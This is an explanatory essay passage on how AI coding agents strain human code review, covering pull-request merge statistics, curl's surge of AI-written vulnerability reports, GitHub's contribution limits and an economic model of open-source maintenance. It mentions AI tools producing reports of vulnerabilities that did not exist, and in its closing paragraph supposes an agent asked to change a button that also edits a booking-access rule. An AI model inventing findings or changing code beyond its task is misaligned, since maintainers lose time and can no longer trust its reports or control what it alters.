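The company didn't undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence against slow damage or hidden flaws, because developers don't undo a change until they notice a problem.

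The company also had unusually good conditions, with many new projects and no limit on what engineers could spend on AI tools. In repositories created before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was only about 12% and wasn't statistically significant. Reviewers may face less pressure where AI adds less code, but He and colleagues didn't report review load separately for old and new projects.

Other companies may face the same pressure, because most now use these tools. He and colleagues cite Google's 2025 DORA report on software delivery, which put adoption at 90%. Google sells AI coding tools, and the adoption figure doesn't show how much code people still review.

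### What happens to agents' pull requests on GitHub

Much of the public evidence comes from AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), researchers often use a subset of 33,596 from more popular repositories because it includes reviews and comments. OpenAI's Codex wrote nearly two-thirds of these and Claude Code only 459. The subset dates from November 2025 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about today's agents.

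*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 closed pull requests by agents in repositories with at least 500 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. Maintainers had merged 6,774 of them, or 61%. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a rejection rate of 46.41% for bug fixes proposed by agents.

Rejected changes take review time too. If every review takes an hour and reviewers accept 61% of changes, each accepted change requires about 1.6 hours of review. A team with 25 hours a week for review would merge about 15 changes.

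*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier work that found maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's in the same popular repositories. Another study found that pull requests written with Claude Code did worse than other pull requests by the same people in the same projects.

Many of these rejections may have little to do with bad code. Common reasons included duplicate work, failing tests and reviewers abandoning the pull request. Consistent with this, *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that information available at submission predicted acceptance very well but time to merge only modestly. The paper suggests that waiting times depend largely on who is available to review and how the project works, as one would expect if changes spend much of their time in a queue.

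The AIDev data also don't separate agents working on their own from agents that a person directed, a limitation that *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out.

### curl's flood of vulnerability reports

Open-source maintainers can't control how much work strangers send them. One example is curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and has many billions of installations. In 2019 the project began paying rewards, called bug bounties, for reports of vulnerabilities. By 2025, it was receiving many AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist.

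Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, tried several remedies, according to the news site LWN. He used a form to ask people whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning people worked badly because they could open a new account the next day. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

The invented reports then almost disappeared, but the workload grew. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Most were now high quality, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI. The maintainers still had to assess the others, which they could no longer dismiss at a glance.

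In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, slides from October, Stenberg (2026) says that each report takes hours to days to assess and that better reports take longer. The fix itself is usually quick. Later that month, curl received about ten reports a day for several days, which would take 20 hours a day to assess even at two hours each.

These reports create the same problem as vibe-coded software, because people can now produce them much faster than anyone can judge them. They also take time away from reviewing code. When curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026, its maintainers went back to pull requests and parts of the program they had neglected, as Stenberg recounts in *What the bliss taught us* (2026).

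AI-assisted pull requests soon became a burden as well. In a weekly email on 24 October, Stenberg (2026) reported a steep rise in them over the previous month or so. Stenberg had no objection to good changes, but the quality varied, and many people pasted in long AI-written explanations instead of answering in their own words. Stenberg suspected some didn't understand the change their agent had made. curl now limits each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI.

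The project also stopped handling low- and medium-severity vulnerability reports in private. Since 26 October, people have had to post them in public, where others can help assess them. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) says that all the key maintainers were overloaded, and that over 90% of earlier reports were below high severity.

Ten days later, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. curl had signed up for the service, and Stenberg notes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that somebody else would probably have found the same problems. Anthropic rated 44 as low severity and one as medium, and included a way to reproduce each problem and, in many cases, a suggested fix. That saves the maintainers some work, but they still have to decide whether each problem is real and whether the fix is right.

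### GitHub's limits on contributions

GitHub has given maintainers several ways to limit the pull requests and issues they receive. In February 2026, GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced that maintainers can turn pull requests off completely or accept them only from collaborators, the people who already have permission to change the project. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026) reports that in June GitHub added a limit on open pull requests from outsiders, followed by an option to let only collaborators open issues (bug reports and requests).

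GitHub said maintainers had repeatedly asked for such controls, according to IT Brief New Zealand. GitHub also sells Copilot, one of the agents that write pull requests, so it profits from some of the activity these settings restrict.

The settings reduce the number of incoming pull requests but don't make reviewers any faster. They can also reduce the number of future reviewers, because people often become maintainers by first sending small changes as strangers. A project that accepts pull requests only from collaborators has to find newcomers another way. curl's limit of two is less restrictive, because anyone can still contribute and a careful newcomer will rarely need more.

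### An economic model of open source under vibe coding

Vibe coding could also leave open-source projects with fewer maintainers by making the work less rewarding. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) explore this with an economic model in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*. Coding agents build applications largely out of open-source packages, but the person giving the instructions may never learn which packages the agent chose. That person won't read a package's documentation, thank its maintainer or buy the paid version.

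The main assumption is that maintainers benefit only from people who use their package directly. This benefit can be money, reputation or job offers. If a share *v* of users reach packages through an AI agent, the maintainer's reward per user falls from its original level *R* to

*R* × (1 − *v*)

AI makes new packages cheaper to build, which encourages people to build more, but developers earn less reward when users go through an agent. The outcome depends on which effect is larger. In Koren and colleagues' example, 70% of users go through an agent. Development then costs about 12% less, but the reward falls by 70%. Any fall of more than about 11% would leave fewer people developing packages than before.

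Koren and colleagues' model predicts that the number of shared packages will fall by 70% in the long run and that their average quality will decline. With the values the researchers prefer, it predicts that users will be about 36% worse off than without vibe coding, even though AI makes each package easier to use. In the short run, while only developers use AI and everyone else still visits the projects, the model predicts more development and better packages.

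Some evidence supports the main assumption. Downloads of Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages, have kept rising, but its creator says visits to its documentation have fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. We can't tell from one company how common this is, and many projects have other income. If companies and foundations paid maintainers regardless of how people used their packages, vibe coding would do much less harm. In the 70% example, 84% of maintainers' rewards would have to come from such sources. Alternatively, users who go through an agent would have to bring in at least 84% as much as direct users, for instance through payments from AI companies.

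Far more people now contact the curl project than before. This only appears to contradict the model, because their reports don't bring in money. Stenberg kept supporting paying customers during the July break, which might have given worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did.

The model also leaves out the review queue, since it treats the cost of releasing and maintaining a package as fixed. In its equations, doubling that cost would halve the number of shared packages. The title's prediction becomes more likely if AI-written reports and pull requests raise maintenance costs, and less likely if AI takes over enough of the maintenance.

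### Whether AI reviewers can lift the limit

*The End of Code Review* argues that human reviewers only need to keep up with a small part of the work: design decisions with lasting consequences, security-critical code in regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. At some companies, agents already review routine changes such as component updates and new tests.

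The team might be able to keep up if half of its 40 weekly changes are routine and a person spends only 15 minutes on each of those after an AI review. If the other 20 still take an hour each, the total is exactly 25 hours. But 20 routine changes is an assumption, and at Google DeepMind about 88% of changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The AI reviewer also has to be accurate enough for people to rely on it, and the best ones still miss many bugs.

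False alarms can use up the time that AI review saves. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) tested an industry claim that AI reviewers can handle 80% of open-source pull requests without people. Among 3,109 pull requests from the AIDev dataset, maintainers merged 45.20% of those that only AI had reviewed, compared with 68.37% of those that only people had reviewed. In 60.2% of the closed pull requests that only AI had reviewed, at most 30% of the feedback was useful by the researchers' measure.

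An AI review often wasn't enough to get a change merged, but the difference in merge rates doesn't show that AI review makes a change less likely to be merged. Maintainers may have ignored some pull requests because they didn't want them, leaving an AI reviewer as the only one to comment. The AI reviewers are also from 2025, and later ones are much better at finding bugs.

Smaller changes could also help. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a finding that maintainers merge larger agent-written changes less often. However, splitting up a change that takes an hour to review helps only if people review the smaller pieces faster or more accurately. Developers using AI may also make larger changes if left to themselves, as they did at the company that doubled its output.

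Better checks before submission are more likely to help. Failing tests are a common reason for rejection, and an agent can run the tests before anyone reviews the change. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) also suggests writing down a project's conventions for AI reviewers, which can't easily infer them from a single change. People would then have to explain each convention only once.

The company that He and colleagues studied is the closest thing to a test of the whole approach. AI reviewers covered most of its changes, output doubled, and the available signs of quality held steady. But people still reviewed about two-thirds of the changes, so we can't tell from this result what would happen if they reviewed only a few.

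He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. The clinic could let an agent change the colour of a button unreviewed, but not the rule about who can see a booking. It would have to apply this policy to the files the agent actually changed, because an agent asked to change only the button may have edited the booking rule too.
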